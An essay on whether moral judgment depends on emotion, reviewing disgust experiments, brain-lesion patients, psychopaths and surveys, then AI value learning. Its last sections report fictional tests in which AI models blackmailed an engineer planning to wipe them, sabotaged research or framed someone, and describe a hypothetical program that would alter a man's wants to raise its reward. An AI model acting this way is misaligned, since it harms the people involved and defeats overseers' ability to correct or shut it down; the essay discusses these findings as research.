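The depressed volunteer and the sociopath who calls murder wrong in a flat voice are imaginary, so philosophers can describe them to suit their theories. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described real patients who seemed to have kept their knowledge of right and wrong but lost much of their capacity to feel. Psychologists have since run many experiments on how far moral judgment depends on emotion.

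Experiments can test whether emotions cause moral judgments and whether people who lack certain emotions can still make them, but they cannot directly test emotivism. As Blanshard pointed out, feeling can influence moral judgment even if moral judgment is not itself feeling. And if Stevenson was right, "fraud is wrong" can express an attitude even when the speaker feels nothing. Moral psychologists also use "emotivism" for a different view, which, as *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* explains, is that people make moral judgments at least partly through feeling. A cognitivist can accept that view.

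The same paper divides the psychological view into three hypotheses:

- Elicitation: moral offences arouse emotions such as disgust.
- Amplification: disgust makes people judge an offence more harshly.
- Moralisation: feeling can make people condemn an act that they would otherwise think innocent.

Elicitation, the claim that moral offences provoke disgust, is the easiest to believe and matters least here. Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, combined 78 studies and found a medium-sized effect. A cognitivist would expect this, because people who recognise that something is bad are often upset by it. Amplification and moralisation would matter more, because in both the feeling comes first and changes the judgment.

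### Disgust on cue

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain why so many experimenters have used disgust. Anger usually comes with the thought that somebody has done wrong, so a link between anger and condemnation would be little evidence that the feeling itself causes the condemnation. Rotting food disgusts us without any such thought. If its smell makes people judge bribery more harshly, the feeling alone seems to be the cause.

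Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, tied disgust to a single word. They hypnotised 64 highly hypnotisable people, told half to feel a sickening pang whenever they read "take" and the other half whenever they read "often", and told everyone to forget the instruction. The participants then read six short stories about wrongdoing, such as one about a congressman who denounces corruption while accepting money from the tobacco lobby. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing "take" and the other "often", and each participant saw the word that triggered their disgust in three of the six. Participants rated how wrong each act was by marking a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

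Among the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction, the average rating was 73.9 for stories with the word and 64.7 for stories without it. In a second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, the difference was smaller (73.4 against 69.6) and was statistically significant on one test but not on another.

The second experiment also included a story without any wrongdoing. Dan, a student representative, picks discussion topics that will interest both professors and students. On average, people who read the story without their word rated his conduct 2.7 out of 100 for wrongness, while those who read it with their word rated it 14. Some people in the latter group looked for a justification. One wrote, "It just seems like he's up to something." This was the most striking evidence for moralisation, but an average of 14 is still close to the end of the line marked "not at all morally wrong".

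Wheatley and Haidt thought their results illustrated Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. But their explanation, that participants took the pang as information about the act, suits a cognitivist at least as well. The participant who suspected Dan was apparently looking for a fact that would account for the feeling. The results can also be explained as an emotivist would explain them, by saying that the participant had come to dislike what Dan did and wanted something to say against him.

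Wheatley and Haidt acknowledged that their experiment did not show that disgust has a special role, because they had not tested other unpleasant feelings. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. The people with a hand in ice water judged the offences most severely.

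### Larger samples

Landy and Goodwin collected 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, in which researchers induced disgust by means unrelated to the offence being judged. On average, disgust made moral judgments 0.11 standard deviations more severe. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 14 points, which is typical for Wheatley and Haidt's stories, this is about 1.5 points.

Even that estimate may be too high. The published experiments had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, so researchers and journals had probably favoured positive results. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this bias, the estimate fell to −0.01. They also point out that many ways of arousing disgust give people something to disapprove of. In one experiment, participants sat at a filthy desk, and they may well have blamed the experimenter for it. Their disapproval, rather than their disgust,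 might have made their moral judgments harsher.

Smells and tastes seemed to affect moral judgment more than pictures did, largely because of one experiment from 2011. Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and found that the bitter drink made moral judgments harsher by more than one standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people, using Wheatley and Haidt's stories.

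| Drink | Average rating of wrongness (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Bitter herbal drink | 70.65 |
| Water | 68.94 |
| Fruit punch | 71.29 |

People who drank the bitter drink rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, but they judged wrongdoing no more harshly than people who had enjoyed their punch. Some analyses found a small difference between the bitter drink and water, particularly among participants who had not guessed the purpose of the study. In that group, the punch drinkers were as harsh as the bitter drinkers, so if the difference is real, it seems to come from drinking something with a flavour.

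Other large studies had similar results. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues found no direct effect of disgust in two samples totaling 1,412 people. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two experiments, with 87 and 510 participants, that directly tested cases like Dan's. Disgust did not make people condemn neutral acts, and the statistical analysis positively supported the hypothesis that it has no effect.

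Salvo and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2025. They combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and estimated the effect of disgust on moral severity at 0.40 standard deviations, nearly four times Landy and Goodwin's 0.11. Nearly half of these studies were correlational, and many compared people who are easily disgusted with people who are not. For disgust felt at the time, the effect was 0.30. That is still much higher than 0.11, but Salvo and colleagues used only published work and did not include the 11 bitter-drink replications or the two large samples of Johnson and colleagues. They also counted attitudes to politics and to other social groups as moral judgments. Eight studies came closest to testing a bare feeling, because the disgust had no particular target and the judgment concerned other people. In those studies, the effect was −0.03.

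The correlation between disgust and strictness is better established. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, analysed data on 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to condemn more (*r* = 0.23). But Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* says there is very little evidence that a lasting trait and a passing state affect moral judgment in the same way. Strictness may also lead to disgust. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people notice dog mess and body odour more because they disapprove of those responsible, and so feel disgust more often.

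As of 2025, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* still treats the role of disgust as an open debate. The large replications suggest that irrelevant disgust has little or no effect on how harshly people judge, and they are better evidence on this narrower question than the new meta-analysis.

This counts against the view that moral judgments follow whatever we happen to feel, but few emotivists held that view. Carnap and Stevenson had both looked beyond passing emotions to lasting attitudes, and a person's settled opposition to bribery should not change because of a nasty drink. People's feelings about the act itself matter more to an emotivist, and the evidence about those is mixed. *Moral judgment as information processing* describes a study in which people read about harmless but revolting acts, such as having sex with a dead chicken and then eating it. Their negative feelings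 predicted their moral judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. Landy and Goodwin cite a study in which people judged a case where someone had to commit incest to prevent a serious harm. There, beliefs about which choice would do the least harm predicted people's judgments better than the relative strength of their disgust and sympathy.

### Damaged emotion

Researchers have studied patients who have lost some of their emotion to find out whether people need it to make moral judgments. Damasio's best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, had a tumour above the eyes. Surgeons removed it along with part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Elliot's memory and intelligence remained good, but he could no longer organise his work, lost his savings in a bad venture and went through two divorces. When he looked at pictures of burning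 houses and injured people, he said such things no longer moved him as they once had. Yet he could still discuss moral problems, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, at least as well as most adults.

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that patients like Elliot refute internalism. They appear to make ordinary moral judgments but often act badly. They also lack the slight increase in sweating that emotional pictures produce in most people, which she took as evidence that their judgments do not motivate them.

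Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the tests asked patients about other people's choices in stories. Nobody had shown that a patient facing his own choice judged "I ought to do this now" and felt no inclination to do it. This is a fair criticism of the evidence. Elliot also failed mostly at planning, and a man who cannot decide which task to do first may still want to do right by his family. Cases like his are even weaker evidence against Smith's version of internalism, which allows an irrational person to make a moral judgment without being moved by it, because Elliot's injury made him less rational.

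Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared the moral judgments of six people who had damage to the ventromedial cortex on both sides with those of 12 people who had other brain damage and 12 healthy people. In one dilemma, enemy soldiers are searching a house where villagers are hiding, and a baby starts to cry. Unless its parent smothers it, the soldiers will find and kill everyone, including the baby. The people with ventromedial damage were more likely than the others to approve of smothering it. They gave much the same answers as the others in simpler cases, such as one in which a mother wants to get rid of an unwanted baby.

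*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists many later studies with similar results, including some of people with frontal head injuries or a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes. It also reports that ventromedial patients sweat less than other people when they consider such dilemmas. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. These patients were more aroused than healthy people and less willing to harm one person to save several. But *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* notes that some studies of frontal injury found no change in patients' choices, though they justified those choices less maturely.

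These findings support the view that emotion influences which moral judgments people make, but they don't show that people need emotion to make moral judgments at all. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* points out that someone may approve of sacrificing one person either because she feels less horror or because she controls her horror better, so her answer alone doesn't show what she feels. The patients also still had emotions. In another study, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that ventromedial patients turned down unfair offers of money more often than other people, apparently out of anger. An emotivist can therefore say that the patients condemned fewer acts because they had lost some of their attitudes but not all.

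A cognitivist can say that the injury impaired the patients' ability to see what matters, or that it freed them from a bias. To choose between these explanations, she would have to decide whether it is right to smother the baby, which she can't learn from a brain scan.

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered similar brain damage before they were 16 months old. Both lied and stole without apparent guilt, and unlike Elliot, they reasoned about moral problems at the level of young children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Elliot had grown up with normal feelings before he lost them. This suggests that people need some emotional capacity to learn morality in the usual way, though there were only two cases, and early brain damage can disrupt many other kinds of learning.

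### Psychopaths

A psychopath's failings look more like those of Qu's sociopath. He may lie, threaten and injure people without remorse, although he is intelligent and can say that these things are wrong. If he really judges them wrong and is not moved at all, internalism is false.

One defence of internalism is that a psychopath doesn't understand what he is saying when he calls an act wrong. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a task that psychologists first used to test children. A child hears that a pupil talked in class and is asked whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three usually say yes, but they say no if the pupil hit someone. They seem to grasp that only some rules depend on authority.

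In 1995 James Blair gave this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths did not distinguish properly between the two kinds of rule. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking either kind was wrong even if the authorities allowed it. One explanation is that they lack empathy and so cannot see that the victim's pain makes hitting different from talking. Blair himself suggested that they wanted to show the staff how well they had learned the rules.

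Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove that incentive. They told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list other people regarded as morally wrong and asked them to pick those acts out, so a prisoner could no longer impress anyone by condemning the whole list. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

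Later findings remain mixed. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, several studies using standard dilemmas found no impairment in psychopaths' judgments about harming people, but the paper's own study of people in the community found differences in judgments about frightening others. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy are linked to opposite moral choices, which may be why studies that use a single total score disagree.

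So the argument that psychopaths do not understand moral rules is weak. But this does not prove that they make moral judgments in the sense that matters to internalists. The 2012 study counted answers as right if they matched those other people had given, so a prisoner could do well by knowing what society condemns, much as Hägerström's visitor from another planet could. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an attempt to separate people's own moral judgments from their judgments about what society accepts. American online workers said either whether they personally found an act acceptable or whether society would. Both their personal standards and their understanding of society's seemed to contribute to the link between psychopathy and their answers.

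The claim that psychopaths are not moved at all also lacks good evidence. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and a man who robs a shop may have felt a faint reluctance that his wish for money outweighed. Internalists require only some degree of motivation, so their thesis is very hard to refute by observing what people do. For the same reason, they can't claim that psychopaths confirm it. A researcher looking for a counterexample would need to show that someone sincerely condemned an act on his own behalf but had no inclination to avoid it, and no one has found a test of sincerity that both sides would accept.

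### Ordinary views of moral truth

Psychologists have also asked people what kind of thing they think a moral claim is. These studies bear more directly on what moral words mean, because how speakers use a word is evidence of its meaning.

Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave students statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes, and asked whether they agreed. They then told each student that someone else disagreed, and asked whether that person must be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was. The students treated moral statements as almost as objective as factual ones, and as much more objective than conventions or tastes. However, their answers varied with the moral issue, and they were far more inclined to think there was a correct answer about robbing a bank than about abortion, even when they held firm opinions on abortion.

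Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright thought questions like these were easy to misread. A student may say that neither person has to be mistaken because she imagines them thinking of different circumstances, or because she isn't sure of her own opinion. Pölzler and Wright therefore explained the main philosophical positions to their participants and checked that they understood them. In their 2020 study, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that the truth of a moral sentence depends both on their own moral beliefs and on those of their culture.

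Jordan Theriault and colleagues (2017) found that people rated moral claims as more like preferences than like facts. In brain scans, moral claims and preferences produced similar activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that is active when we think about other people's minds. Moral claims and factual claims shared no such activity. Further analysis suggested that the overlap arose because both moral claims and preferences make people think about mental states. This does not show that moral claims express attitudes, because a sentence such as "Anna believes that it will rain" also makes us think about a mental state and is still true or false.

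Counting studies is a risky way to choose between these results, because the answers depend so much on how researchers phrase the question. Even trained philosophers find the options hard to keep apart, and someone who has never considered them may make up an answer on the spot. The safest conclusion is that many people do not have one settled view that covers both murder and abortion.

Even if most people rejected objective moral truth, this would support emotivism less than it might seem. A person who thinks that "polygamy is wrong" is true in her culture and false in another still thinks it can be true, which is a kind of subjectivism. An emotivist can reply that people may use a word competently without being able to explain how they use it, just as most English speakers cannot state the rule for using "the". But if he sets aside what people think about their moral claims, he cannot rely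 on the surveys in which they compare those claims to preferences.

### Emotivists, cognitivists and error theorists

Emotivists can accept all the results on disgust and brain damage as long as they identify moral judgments with lasting attitudes. This makes their theory harder to refute, but also harder to test. To refute it, an experimenter would need to find a person who had no attitudes for or against anything but still made moral judgments of his own, and no patient has come close to that.

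Findings about what causes moral judgments threaten cognitivism even less. If the disgust effect had turned out to be large, cognitivists could have treated it as a bias, like the effect of a wine's price on people's opinion of its taste. Cognitivists who are also internalists must explain psychopaths, but they can give the same explanation as emotivists. Those who reject internalism can accept that psychopaths really make the moral judgments they claim to make.

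The surveys matter most to error theorists. They can accept any account of how feelings lead people to condemn things, and may welcome it as support for Hägerström's idea of projection. But they also hold that moral speakers claim to describe objective values. Goodwin and Darley's students seem to have made such a claim about bank robbery. If Pölzler and Wright's participants meant what they said, however, many speakers make no such claim. Error theorists could then accuse those speakers of error only by arguing that their words make the claim, contrary to what the speakers say they mean.

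## Whether machines can learn values from facts, 2018 to 2026

Programmers now build systems whose position resembles that of Hägerström's emotionless visitor from another planet. Some programs are designed to infer what people want from what they do. Language models, trained on huge amounts of text, answer moral questions at length, though nobody knows whether the models feel anything.

Such a system might know what people value, be disposed to act on it, or value something itself, and it could do one of these without the others. A swindler knows what his victims value and uses that knowledge against them. A guide dog is disposed to protect its owner by stopping at kerbs, but it has no opinion about the worth of human life. Engineers can test a machine's knowledge and dispositions, but whether it could value anything depends on what valuing is, which emotivists and cognitivists disagree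 about.

### Cake and salad

Designers sometimes tell a program what to aim for by writing a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Reward functions are easy to get wrong. In a boat-racing game, a program got a high score by going round in circles and crashing, and it never finished the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead infers the reward function from what people do. This usually requires assuming that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error.

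Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper they presented at a conference in 2018, asked what a program could infer without that assumption. They describe a person with three objects:

- A policy π gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A reward function *R* gives a number from −1 to 1 for each action in each situation, and stands for what the person wants.
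- A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes.

A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching. Their first theorem says:

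*For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.*

To prove it, let *p* be the planner that produces π from every reward function. Then *p* produces π from *R*. The proof is trivial, as they say, but it means that no behaviour can rule out any reward function.

Take a man who always picks cake over salad. At least three descriptions fit him:

| Description | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How he chooses | What he picks |
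|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher number | Cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower number | Cake |
| Indifferent man | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the numbers are | Cake |

More observation does not help. He may cross town for cake, pay extra for it and send back a salad, but a perfectly irrational cake hater, who always does the opposite of what would serve him, would do all this too. We can't settle the matter by asking him, since his answer is one more action, and the cake hater would also say that he loves cake.

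This ignorance limits how well a machine can help. Regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward he gets. Suppose a robot orders the man's lunch. If it orders cake, and he values cake at −1 and salad at 1, the regret is 2, which is the worst possible. If it orders salad and his values are the reverse, the regret is also 2. If the robot tosses a coin, the expected reward is 0 when the best choice would have brought 1, so the regret is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

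Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because whether the man likes cake is a fact about him, even if we can't deduce it from his behaviour. Hägerström had distinguished "Peter values this" from "this has real value", and the theorem concerns only the first. A program that found out that the man wants cake would still need another premise to conclude that he ought to have it.

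The comparison works better if "irrational" is a value word. To choose between the cake lover and the cake hater, the program has to classify some of the man's actions as mistakes, and perhaps nobody can call an action a mistake without some standard of how he ought to choose. Korsgaard raised the same objection to the claim that Kant's talk of reason is purely factual. But a Humean can treat the standard as factual by asking only whether the action gets the man what he wants. On this view, the theorem shows that wants are hidden, as many ordinary facts are.

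### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists are used to having more than one theory that fits the evidence. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and a scientist normally prefers a simple one, a preference called Occam's razor. It seems to count against the theory that the person hates cake, which requires them to be wrong about everything in exactly the way that would produce the observed behavior.

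Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. By this measure the strange descriptions are among the simplest available:

1. Take the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the man's behaviour, and call its complexity *K*.
2. Apply the planner to the reward function. This takes one short instruction, and the result is his policy π.
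3. Write a planner that produces π from any reward function, and pair it with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. This also takes only a short instruction.
4. The complexity of the new pair is therefore at most *K* + *c*, where *c* is the small number of extra symbols in the instructions.

So three descriptions of the man are about as simple as any description can be. In the first, he is indifferent to everything. In the second, he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does, even when he trips on the stairs. In the third, which is the opposite of the second, everything he does is a mistake.

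We might exclude these three by hand and look only at sensible descriptions. Suppose one of them, (*p*, *R*), correctly describes the man as liking cake, disliking being ill and tending to forget about tomorrow. Define −*p* as the planner that, given any reward function, does what *p* would do given its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives the same result as *p* applied to *R*, since the two minus signs cancel. The reversed description, on which he hates everything he seems to like, is only two minus signs longer.

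These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct description and every other description is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but admit that no one has defined precisely what makes a language reasonable. They also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the main problem.

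They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible description of a human being is much more complex than the strange ones, so that Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of a person's planner would have to give the size of this effect for that person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Ideas of what is rational also differ between cultures, and people change their own minds about it, so any one description includes many choices that the person's behaviour does not dictate. This argument is plausible, but their case does not need it, because simplicity is already of little use for learning what people want if it cannot distinguish their preferences from the exact opposite.

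The theorem does assume that the program knows only what the man does. It might do better if it could also see how he makes his decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob has been betting as if his hand were stronger, and Alice calls his bet instead of folding. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If we could see how she reached her decision, we would know whether she used the cards or Bob's manner.

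We can't read the procedure, though, without knowing which part of it stands for the cards and which for Bob. Unlike some computer programs, a brain has no labels to help us. This is a serious practical difficulty, and it may be impossible to interpret a brain without assuming that its owner is fairly sensible. But the difficulty is in finding out how brains work, and the theorem does not show that it can't be solved.

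### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People can tell that a friend likes cake, and they usually agree about it. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share some assumptions they did not learn by observation. They call these "normative assumptions". An example would be that people mostly choose what they want when the choice is easy.

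Given an assumption of this kind, a program can learn a lot. One popular assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that the probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. If a man picks cake on four days out of five, then

*e*^*R*(cake) ÷ *e*^*R*(salad) = 4

and *R*(cake) − *R*(salad) = ln 4, or about 1.4. The program has found out which he prefers and by how much.

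The program's inference is sound only if the assumption is true. Suppose the man is trying to lose weight and gives in at the counter four days out of five. The program will still infer that he prefers cake by 1.4, because it treats errors as random and his always go the same way. Owain Evans and colleagues therefore wrote particular biases into the planner, such as overweighting the near future, and had the program infer a person's biases and preferences together. A later method, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. Each of these methods begins with an assumption about how people choose. If people were perfectly rational, a program could remove most of the ambiguity about their reward functions by watching them in enough different environments. The scale would remain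 ambiguous, but this is harmless because doubling all the numbers in a reward function doesn't change anyone's choices.

It is doubtful that these assumptions deserve the name "normative". "People usually choose what they want when the choice is easy" looks like a claim about psychology, which could be true or false. We may also have evidence that the program lacks, because each of us knows from experience what it is like to want cake and reach for it. However, some questions about what people want do seem to need a value judgment, especially when a machine can change what they want.

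Imagine a program that can either serve a man's present wants, which would bring him at most 10 units of reward, or alter his brain so that he wants only to count pebbles. Counting pebbles would score 1,000 by his new wants and 5 by his old ones. The program is 99 per cent sure that only the old wants matter, and gives a probability of 1 per cent to the view that satisfying the new ones would be just as good. The expected value of altering him is then

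0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 14.95

which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann set out the general form of this calculation to show how a machine might come to override human preferences. Watching the man afterwards would not correct the program, because he would happily count pebbles on either view. To decide whether it has helped him or wronged him, we need an opinion about whose wants count, and this is much closer to what Hume meant by "ought" than the question of whether he likes cake.

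### Training and deriving

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) applies the is-ought gap to nearly every method of giving an AI system human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In another method, developers write down principles and train the model to follow them. Spizzirri argues that all such training uses descriptive data. Someone who marks answer A as better than answer B may be acting on a deep moral commitment, a whim or a wish to fit in, or may have misread the question. The record is the same in each case, and more such records will not show what that person ought to have chosen.

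Training a model is more like raising a child than like deduction, so this objection is not a strong one. A mother who praises her son when he shares his toys wants him to become someone who shares. She is not giving him premises from which a duty to share follows, so the is-ought gap does not prevent her from succeeding. Developers likewise adjust the numbers inside a model until it tends to give answers they approve of. They supply the value judgment when they decide what to approve of. Stevenson, who accepted the is-ought gap, thought that people influence one another's attitudes in much this way.

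Spizzirri considers a related reply, that designers could assume a framework of values and use the data only to fill in the details. He answers that the is-ought gap then arises for the framework itself. That is true, but a designer who openly assumes that people's wishes matter has not claimed to derive this from anything. She has separated her own values from the factual questions about how to promote them, as Carnap recommended.

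Spizzirri argues more convincingly that the data don't determine what a model has learned. A model that never lied during training may have become honest in general, or only where someone might catch it lying. But this is the ordinary problem of predicting future behaviour from past behaviour, and engineers can reduce the uncertainty by testing the model in new situations.

Besides the is-ought gap, Spizzirri relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single scale can rank every outcome. He also relies on the fact that AI systems change the world in which people first stated their values. For example, developers might train a model to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If the model later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, "transparent" has two meanings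 that nobody had needed to separate before.

Spizzirri concludes that developers should keep revising a system's values as it is used rather than fix them in advance. The example of transparency supports this well, but the is-ought gap does not, because if facts about people's past choices can't show what they ought to choose, facts about their current choices can't either. Spizzirri himself accepts that the gap recurs every time people are asked to judge a case.

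### Declared values and choices

If training works by changing dispositions, we can ask what dispositions models have acquired. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the values that models declare with the choices they make. To measure declared values, the researchers used a standard psychological questionnaire in which people say how much they resemble the person in each of 40 short portraits. It measures ten values, including security, tradition, power and benevolence. To test choices, they took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as work, money and marriage. Two language models wrote ten possible actions for each request, one for each value, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 questions with four options each.

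Ten models and 55 Americans answered both sets of questions. Each American got about 110 of the requests, and the researchers kept the answers of the 47 who passed enough attention checks. They then calculated the correlation between the two measures, which is 1 if the measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation averaged 0.32 for the models and was 0.41 for the people.

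Like people, the models therefore did not choose as they said they would. The difference between 0.32 and 0.41 means little, because each correlation is based on only ten values. A low correlation also does not prove hypocrisy, since a woman may think tradition unimportant in general but recommend the traditional course in a quarrel over a family wedding. Saying that a model "enacts" a value by choosing an option in a multiple-choice question overstates what it does, because the choice affects no one.

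The ten models also agreed with one another more than people did. The choices of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.99, whether their developers were American or Chinese, while the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' choices matched the average human choices almost perfectly.

The figures show that a system can give fluent answers about values that poorly predict its choices. They are weak evidence about current models, because all ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

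### Emotional words without emotions

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, ran an experiment like the studies of disgust in people. They took thousands of short descriptions of disputed conduct, such as buying a puppy from a breeder when shelters are full, and added an emotion to each. In one version the narrator bought the puppy "feeling joy", and in another "feeling remorse". Seven language models rated how acceptable the conduct was from 1 to 7.

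Saim and Jiang also used sets of four similar claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary (reasonable) or because she cheated on him (unreasonable). They counted how often adding an emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

| Model | Average change with a positive emotion | Average change with a negative emotion | Order reversed (positive / negative emotion) |
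|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |

The large effects come from small models, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both now old too, changed their ratings much less. Four human raters, who judged 100 of the descriptions, gave slightly higher ratings on average when they read a negative emotion, and only one followed the pattern common among the models. Four people are too few to show how people in general would respond.

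Wheatley and Haidt made their participants feel disgust, but in this experiment the person in the story has the emotion, which can be a relevant fact. Someone who acts with remorse may know he is doing wrong, and most of the models treated remorse as a reason for leniency. A judge without feelings could reason the same way. The small models may only have learned from their training text that approving words tend to occur together. Either way, a machine's moral judgments can vary with emotional language even if it has no emotions, so this sensitivity is no evidence that it values anything.

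### How far trained dispositions carry over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked at actions in more detail. The AI company Anthropic had found that its Claude models and those of other companies sometimes did seriously wrong things in fictional tests. In one test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Across three such tests, which offered a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did so an average of 22 per cent of the time.

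They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it. The rate fell only to 15 per cent, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. They then used examples in which the assistant also discusses its values and explains why it refuses, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A quite different kind of training worked just as well with about a tenth as much text. In these examples, a person facing a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, asks the assistant for advice and gets a careful answer. The assistant itself has no temptation to resist. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude revised each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers left out this revision, the rate was 19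 per cent.

Training on imitations of the test reduced bad behaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never committed blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models trained in other ways. Training on the advice examples gave better results on the audits as well. So did training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, even though these had nothing to do with blackmail.

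The experiments do not show that Claude learned to be moved by reasons, as Kant thought a rational being could be. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work. A model can learn more from an explanation than from a bare refusal about the kind of assistant it should imitate, and this could account for the improvement whether or not the reasons themselves move it. Two other findings suggest that the values belonged partly to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, and the later Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe.

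Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a test the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models more than four times as large. But researchers already had good tests for these faults. Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

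Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to find out why they act as they do. His team therefore inspects the activity inside the models. Researchers who study psychopaths have a similar problem, since a psychopath who knows what others condemn can give all the right answers. Researchers who study models can at least examine this internal activity and change it.

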